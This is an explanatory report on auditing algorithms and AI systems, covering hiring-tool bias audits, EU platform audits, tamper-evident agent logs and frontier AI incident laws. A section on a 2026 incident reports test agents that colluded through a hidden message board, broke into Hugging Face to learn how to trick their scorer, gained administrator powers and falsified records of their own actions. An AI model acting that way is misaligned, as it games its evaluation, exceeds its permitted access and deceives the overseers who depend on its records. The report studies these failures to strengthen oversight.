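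A fee below the cost of the work is another sign, and anyone who knows the fee and the usual daily rate can check for it. Suppose a certifier charges £1,500 to audit a factory and an inspector costs £500 a day. The fee pays for three days, or about 24 hours. If the report lists 60 private interviews of 20 minutes each, the interviews took 20 hours, which leaves four for the building, the wage records, the travel and the writing. Either the certifier lost money or somebody skipped part of the work. Some firms do accept a loss on an audit to win consulting contracts, but that is also a concern.

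Other signs require a look at how the auditor worked, or at several of her reports together.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence came through the audited body | The description of methods; inspectors' reports on the auditor | No outsider has the information |
| The auditor announced every visit | The contract or the certification rules | Staff needed time to find the files |
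| Every finding concerns paperwork | Several reports by the same auditor | The work is sound and the filing is bad |
| Almost no client fails | Other auditors' results for similar clients | The auditor turns away weak clients |
| Clean reports continue despite complaints | Court cases, unions, former staff | The complaints are mistaken |

Complaints deserve particular attention because they can come from people who have seen the work, and sometimes the auditor has already received one. In 2016 an EY employee warned the firm that managers at Wirecard might have committed fraud. EY looked into the claim, then approved three more years of accounts.

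## What compulsory audits and registers of algorithms have achieved

Governments have begun to require audits and public registers of software that makes or shapes decisions about people. New York City makes employers commission a yearly bias audit of the tools that screen job applicants. The European Union makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit of how well they follow its Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content, advertising and the platforms' wider risks. The British government tells its departments to publish a description of each algorithm that significantly affects the public.

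| | New York City: Local Law 144 | EU: Digital Services Act, Article 37 | UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Employers and agencies that use certain hiring or promotion tools | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Central government departments and many of the bodies they sponsor |
| What the auditor checks | Selection rates by sex and race | Compliance with the Act's duties and with voluntary codes | There is no auditor |
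| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The European Commission | The public body |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report and the platform's response, minus confidential parts | A record on a central government website |
| Who enforces | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The government itself, without fines |

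### How New York measures bias

The central figure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 100 men and 60 women to the next stage. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. American federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

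Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a serious disparity. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, but if an employer interviews only the top 5%, almost all of them could still be men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that the required figures often do not represent how employers use the tools.

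Another concern is applicants who leave the questions on sex or race blank. Suppose that a tool passes 100 of 200 men and 84 of 200 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.84. It also passes 30 of 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the true rate for women would be 114 out of 300, or 38%, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. That is the extreme case, but Gerchick and her colleagues found that missing answers could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8. Auditors may also leave out any racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly affects Indigenous applicants.

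*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle how an auditor should get access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Two careful auditors could therefore examine the same tool and publish different figures.

### Employers who posted nothing

In late 2023, a few months after New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the use of such a tool, and 11 had posted both. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect other parts of the job market.

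These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no such software. Others may have decided that theirs was exempt, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. For example, the law covers a tool whose score counts for 40% of the decision when interviews and experience count for 30% each. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it no longer has to have the tool audited or notify applicants. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

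Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, a real effect that nobody could have seen from its website.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These clients had a financial reason not to publish, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts all year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case that costs far more.

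A wider search also found few audits. Gerchick and her colleagues spent hundreds of hours on it and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

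### The state audits the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints from the public, so the auditors telephoned its helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the matter up with the employer.

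The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department took the 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that posted nothing.

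In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that her agency was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new money for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it had received few complaints. This offers little reassurance, because applicants did not usually know when software had rejected them and their calls did not reliably reach the right office.

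The department told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included routing complaints properly and asking for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave the silent employers unexamined.

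The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. That autumn the department warned about algorithms that harm consumers and workers, and proposed a rule that companies cannot escape liability under consumer law by blaming their technology.

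Hiring shows less sign of change. Levine's largest settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on pedicabs, storage and hidden fees, but no changes to the bias audit rules. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

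A state law may do more. Since December 2025, New York's human rights law has expressly let people sue over practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. This gives employers a good reason to test their software, but it could also make them warier of publishing the results, since they have good reason to share them only with their lawyers.

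### Europe's platform audits

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which services are large enough to need an audit. This removes most of the doubt about who is covered, and anyone can notice if a designated platform has not published its report. A company can dispute its designation in court, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando did, but both lost at first instance in 2025.

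The audit is much broader than New York's. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), auditors must check everything from risk assessments and advertising to the platform's transparency reports, along with any voluntary codes it has signed. The platform must give them access to its data and premises. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. As with a financial audit, though, the platform chooses and pays its auditor.

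A European Commission regulation also sets out how to conduct the audits. It requires reasonable assurance, and the auditor must weigh inherent, control and detection risk, much as the oven maker's auditor did. She then gives an opinion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If an opinion is not positive, she recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on what it will do. The platform may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

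The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. According to *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact by staff of the audit firm KPMG, 18 of 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified overall opinion. Yet KPMG (2026) counts 72% of opinions in that round as positive, 17% as positive with comments and only 11% as negative. These figures evidently refer to individual obligations, and each platform has many, so an overall failure is weak evidence of how bad a platform is. A platform with 30 obligations, each with an 11% chance of a negative opinion, would have only about a 3% chance of receiving none (0.89 to the 30th power).

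In the Digital Services Act audit reports published in November 2025, positive opinions rose to 79% and negative ones fell to 6%. Content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. KPMG, which sells audits, calls the overall change a steady improvement, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend. Platforms may have complied better, but auditors may also have become easier to satisfy, or platforms may have learned to word their own targets so that they can meet them.

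Platforms can set their own benchmarks for the audits because many duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) are vague. For example, the Act requires them to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner without setting a deadline. One platform could set itself a limit of a day and another a limit of a week, and both could pass. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some audit reports at least disclose the benchmarks platforms set for themselves. Zornetta contrasts the DSA audits with financial auditing, which has had decades to develop its standards. Platforms still report in different formats and use different measures, so readers can't easily compare them.

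*From First to Second Iteration*, by the campaign groups Liberties and EPD, examined the platforms' own reports on risks to elections and public debate, which the auditors have to assess. It found no substantive development between the earlier reports and those of November 2025. The share of positive audit opinions can rise without the platforms analysing the risks more thoroughly.

### When the auditor criticised X

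X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest comparison between an auditor's findings and the regulator's. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers and made unfavourable findings on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, inadequate advertisement archive and obstruction of researchers.

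Both the auditor, FTI, and the Commission found fault with X. But the Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before FTI's report came out, so FTI did not have to discover the problems itself. Auditors' and the Commission's findings are harder to compare for other platforms. KPMG notes that open investigations constrained the overall conclusions in the second round of audits, so there may be no auditor's opinion on some of the most disputed points.

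X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. DSA Observatory reads this as a way to avoid carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but the Act doesn't stop a platform from dropping a strict auditor, and other audit firms will have noticed what happened to FTI. Gujarat's plants could also drop strict auditors until software began to assign their auditors.

### Britain's register

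A record under the British standard describes what data and technology a tool uses and how the department manages the risks. It also describes the part that trained staff play in the decision, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. Under the official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, departments may withhold details that would, for example, endanger safety, hamper the police or help people cheat the system.

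In a case like Robodebt, such a record would have had to mention the income averaging, and a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw. But the officials running the scheme would have written the record, and they might well have described the method as a routine check.

Departments were slow to publish. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for them, but only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. That March, the Public Accounts Committee warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. The government then promised to publish, by the end of the year, records for all the relevant tools its departments had identified by March 2025. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a sympathetic account on the OECD's AI policy site, it met this target, and the total had reached 125 by April 2026.

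Nobody knows what percentage of the tools in use the 125 records cover. The target covered tools that departments had identified, so a department that overlooked half of its algorithms could still meet it. It also left out the departments' associated public bodies, some of which deal with far more of the public than a ministry does. Local councils, hospitals and the police are encouraged but not required to take part. The government is still considering the recommendations from its latest review, which it carried out with CEIMIA, a research centre in Montreal.

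New York City has the same difficulty with its register of the algorithms its agencies use. The 2026 edition listed a record number of tools, but state auditors pointed out that the city relies on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### What money, redrafting and better measures would each fix

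Suppose New York's department had unlimited money. It could answer every complaint, read every audit and ask employers that had posted nothing to explain how they hire. Most of the failures that the state's auditors found would disappear, so those are failures of enforcement. (Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it did.)

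Even a well-funded department could not make an employer abandon a tool with a ratio of 0.6, or require an audit from one that had lawfully cut the software's weight to 30%. It would also have no authority over the vendors, who build the tools and hold much of the data. Only the council can remove the first two limits, by redrafting the law, and it has limited power over vendors outside the city.

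Europe has the opposite balance. The Commission can impose huge fines and knows exactly who must comply, but the Act lets platforms pick their auditors and drop them. Better drafting could fix that, but not the loose meaning of "timely", because legislators can't set a sensible number until somebody has worked out what good performance looks like. Even an agreed number won't help if it measures the wrong thing, as New York's comparison with the median shows.

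In Britain, a deadline from the centre of government got more records published than the original announcement did, which suggests that lack of enforcement was the main obstacle to publication. More pressure would not make the records accurate, because the standard does not provide for outside checks. It also has no agreed measure of error or harm, so a reader may learn what a tool is for without learning how often it is wrong.

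Gerchick and her colleagues recommend collecting audits in one place, in a standard format, and keeping old editions. Britain already has a central website for its records, and New York could set one up cheaply. A website alone would not expose an employer that never files anything. To address that, the city could adapt a rule from ancient Athens, where even an official who had handled no public money had to file a statement saying so. New York could require every large employer to declare each year which hiring software it uses and why any of it is exempt. An outsider could then treat a missing declaration as a violation and challenge a false one.

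## Logging what AI systems do and how they were built

A rejected job applicant could learn from a yearly declaration that an employer uses screening software, but not what the software did with her application. To find that out, a court or an auditor needs a log, which is a system's automatic record of its own events. Logs matter more now that companies use AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. An agent's log should record the agent's inputs, each use of a tool, its outputs, its permissions and the person responsible for it, so that an outsider can establish what the agent did and who allowed it.

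Development records cover how a company built an AI system and decided to use it, including training runs, test results, release decisions and use inside the company before release. Outsiders can use these records to investigate what the company knew about the system when it began using it. Developers should keep bad test results too, for the same reason that American auditors must keep documents that contradict their conclusions.

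*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an invented example that needs both kinds of record. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later tell her that it doesn't suit her income. The conversation log shows what the chatbot told her, but not whether that version had passed the bank's tests, who approved it for customers, or whether someone had changed its instructions the week before. In many companies those facts are scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and emails.

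### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires records of what "high-risk" AI systems do and how they were built. These systems include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
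| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months, unless another law differs |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control | Six months, unless another law differs |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation, which covers design, training data and signed test reports | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Since August 2025, developers of most new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to document how they train and test them and show the documents to the EU's AI Office on request.

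The gap between the six-month minimum for logs and the ten years for records of how a system was built could cause problems. An applicant who learns after a year that software rejected her may find that the provider can still show how it built the system, but the employer has lawfully deleted the log of her application. A company must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but one that fears lawsuits may well read that requirement narrowly.

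Article 12 also leaves most of the logs' content open. It requires logs to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific items only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the choice of items matters. Suppose a company requires an agent to get a manager's approval before emailing customer data. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed, however many entries the log has. The paper calls such a rule undecidable from the record.

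### Three entries and their fingerprints

The Act doesn't specify any technical protection against rewriting a log. Engineers usually protect logs with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

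In a hash chain, each entry also stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to £40 but pays out £400. (Real fingerprints are much longer than these invented ones.)

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint of the previous entry | This entry's own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager allows refunds up to £40 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent refunds £400 | 7c1e | b204 |
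| 3 | Agent emails the customer | b204 | e3d7 |

The manager changes £40 to £400 in entry 1 to hide that the agent broke its limit. The fingerprint of entry 1 is now 19fd, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. If he replaces 7c1e with 19fd in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the b204 stored in entry 3.

In double-entry bookkeeping, one false entry also requires another. But a clerk has to invent each further lie, whereas a computer can recalculate a whole chain in moments. If the manager controls the log, he can rewrite all three entries, and the forged chain will be consistent.

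He can't do this undetected if an outsider already holds e3d7. So the company has to deposit its newest fingerprint regularly with a regulator, an audit firm or a public ledger. The outsider learns nothing about the refund from those four characters, but can later check that the chain still leads to them. He can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit without being detected, so hourly deposits protect more entries than monthly ones.

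Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry held its fingerprint. They also kept two versions of the log, as a company might to show one to its regulator and another to a customer. The chain never detected this because each version was internally consistent, but comparing the versions with fingerprints stored externally exposed it every time.

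### Finding one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the newest fingerprint in a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry recorded since. Checking is much quicker when the fingerprints are arranged in a tree, known as a Merkle tree.

If a log has 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the company combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs and takes the fingerprint of each pair, which leaves 524,288. It repeats this until, after 20 rounds in total, a single fingerprint remains, called the root. The company then deposits the root with an outsider.

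To prove that an entry was in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and 20 other fingerprints, one from each round. She computes the entry's fingerprint, combines it with the first of the 20, takes the fingerprint of the result, combines that with the next, and so on. If the result after 20 steps matches the root, the entry was in the log. The 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log would add only one more. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other million or so entries, which helps protect privacy when they concern other people.

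### What nobody entered

A chain or a tree can show that nobody altered the entries after the company lodged the fingerprint, but not that the company entered everything, a weakness it shares with double-entry books. If an agent acts through a channel that the recorder doesn't monitor, the log will have no gap, because no entry was ever made. Bindschaedler and colleagues say outright that completeness is not among their goals.

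The method also protects false entries as well as true ones. It would have preserved Horizon's imaginary shortfalls faithfully.

An auditor can look for missing entries by checking the log against someone else's records. If the shop's bank lists 500 refunds and the agent's log contains 480, the other 20 need explaining. This works for payments and for messages to other companies, but not for actions that no outside party records. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in secure hardware that can prove to a third party that nobody has modified its software. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built such a system.

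### What the designs cost

The design by Ojewale and colleagues covers a model from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents. Small pieces of software record each training run, test and change of settings in a single hash-chained log. People add entries when they approve a release, waive a control or vouch for something, such as a dataset's licence, and must give their reasons. An industry could then require each deployment in the log to have an earlier approval, and a computer could check this. The researchers wrote a small working version and call the extra burden modest, but they did not publish measurements of that burden.

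Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor must be able to establish what an AI agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible and whether the record is intact. They report tests of a tool that checks each action before the agent carries it out and then signs a record of it. The tool added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a language model takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. However, it reliably identified only the agent that acted, not the other agents or people who had passed the task along. All the evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit with them.

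Bindschaedler and colleagues measured only the recording of events, which is much faster than checking each action. Their full system took a median of 48 millionths of a second to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. A million events would therefore fill about half a gigabyte. They estimated that posting fingerprints to a public blockchain once every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and almost $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. Companies that can agree on a trusted intermediary may not need a blockchain. Most of these figures come from simulated work, and the check against real agents covered only 38 events.

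Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not keeping a tamper-evident log, at least for agents that act a few times a minute. A chatbot with millions of users would produce far more data, mostly because of the text they type.

### Other people's secrets

That text can include medical questions, trade secrets and complaints about a manager. An employer could also use an agent's log to watch the employee who works with it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about each exchange, such as its time and the model version, instead of the full text where possible. They also recommend recording each time someone reads the log. But an auditor who knows only that an agent sent an email at 10:14 can't tell whether the email disclosed a customer's address. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records conflict with data protection rules and don't claim to have resolved the conflict.

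In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event is encrypted with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of 1,000 and keep the rest closed. Removing an entry would break the chain, but the company can effectively delete it by destroying the keys, which makes the content unreadable while the fingerprints still match. The paper does not say whether this would satisfy European data protection law. It also warns that each batch of events has a master key, and a court that obtains it can read the whole batch.

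### The records OpenAI showed to outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no payment. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

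OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to leave messages for one another. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had isolated after the incident.

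For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board in that test. To check for missing records, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so the set covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

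METR used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available. The agents' instructions required them to solve each task only in a specified way, which was impossible for many of the tasks. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

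In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would be harder to notice. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. A company can prevent this only by running the recorder somewhere the agent can't reach.

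Fingerprints could also have helped show whether anyone had altered messages on the board. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. But according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrators' powers over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. If OpenAI had been lodging the board's fingerprint with an outsider every hour, the investigators could have checked the earlier messages for changes, rather than only being able to say that changes were unlikely.

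The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence. They tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could find the exact time. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

### The cost of reading

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of about four characters each, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Searching them was far more expensive. METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free, to have AI agents do it.

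Those agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about the conduct of other copies of itself. An auditor would ideally use another developer's model, though the developer being audited might not want to give a competitor's model access to its records.

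### What the investigation left out

OpenAI agreed to seven questions and chose the dates they covered. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence that the NTSB has after an air crash.

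The agreed questions did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents took orders from one another, but checking this was out of scope. It would require reviewing the development records and comparing earlier versions of the model, because transcripts begin after training has finished. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Such a full investigation could take weeks or months.

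The AI Act's logging rules would probably not have helped here even if they had been in force. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a system before it goes on the market, and most of these agents ran on a research model in the company's own test.

### Whether a model's reasoning explains its conduct

The investigators relied heavily on what the agents wrote to themselves before acting, which researchers call a chain of thought. They could tell from the actions that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and from the written reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because they thought it would help the group.

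Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such reasoning out of their log because it differs between models and versions, it can expose private information and trade secrets, and some developers' contracts may forbid customers to record it. These reasons are sensible for a business that uses another company's model but weaker for the developer, which may have no other evidence of motive.

A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reached an answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with added hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an auditor can't assume that a model writes down everything that influenced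 it.

Reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat therefore deserves more weight than reasoning that looks innocent, much as a court gives more weight to a confession than to a denial. It is stronger evidence still if it matches what the agent then did. The Hugging Face transcripts meet both conditions, since the agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer and their messages to one another confirm this. An explanation that a model gives only when an investigator later asks for one is weaker evidence, like the council officer's late note about his phone calls.

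How far to trust the reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the model. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, according to METR, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although they went to great lengths to disguise their actions. An auditor who wants to rely on a model's reasoning should therefore ask for development records that show whether anyone trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

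## Incident reports and safety disclosures by AI developers

The investigators who examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack needed the company's consent for their questions, dates and access. But laws in three American states and the European Union now require developers of the most capable AI models to describe in advance how they manage risks, and to report certain incidents afterwards.

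Of these laws, only California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act are in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No | No; frameworks and audits start in 2028 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
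| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What counts as an incident | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Closely similar | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
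| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, model reports, and a yearly anonymised incident summary from 2027 | Frameworks and model reports | As in California, plus redacted audits; incident summaries from 2029 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed |
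| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle the risk of such incidents | None in the act | Staff who handle the risk of such incidents | Workers generally, under the 2019 directive |

### Companies write their own safety rules

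SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large AI developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. It must also cover models that only the company's staff use and explain how the company secures model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy of a model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

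The state holds each company to its own promises instead of setting a maximum acceptable risk, so a company that promises less can comply more easily. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public may therefore not learn of a weaker rule until a month after the company adopts it.

Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used internally.

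The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of this. It adds a yearly outside audit and requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help readers compare them.

In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on the most capable models. Signatories, including OpenAI, give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore gets more detail than California's regulator does, though the European public may get less than the public in California.

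### Which incidents count

In California and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

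New York's law closely matches these definitions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The reporting thresholds are high. Even if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would normally not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage.

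Deception is the only ground for reporting a near miss. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since some agents falsified the records of their actions. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it could argue that the test invited deception.

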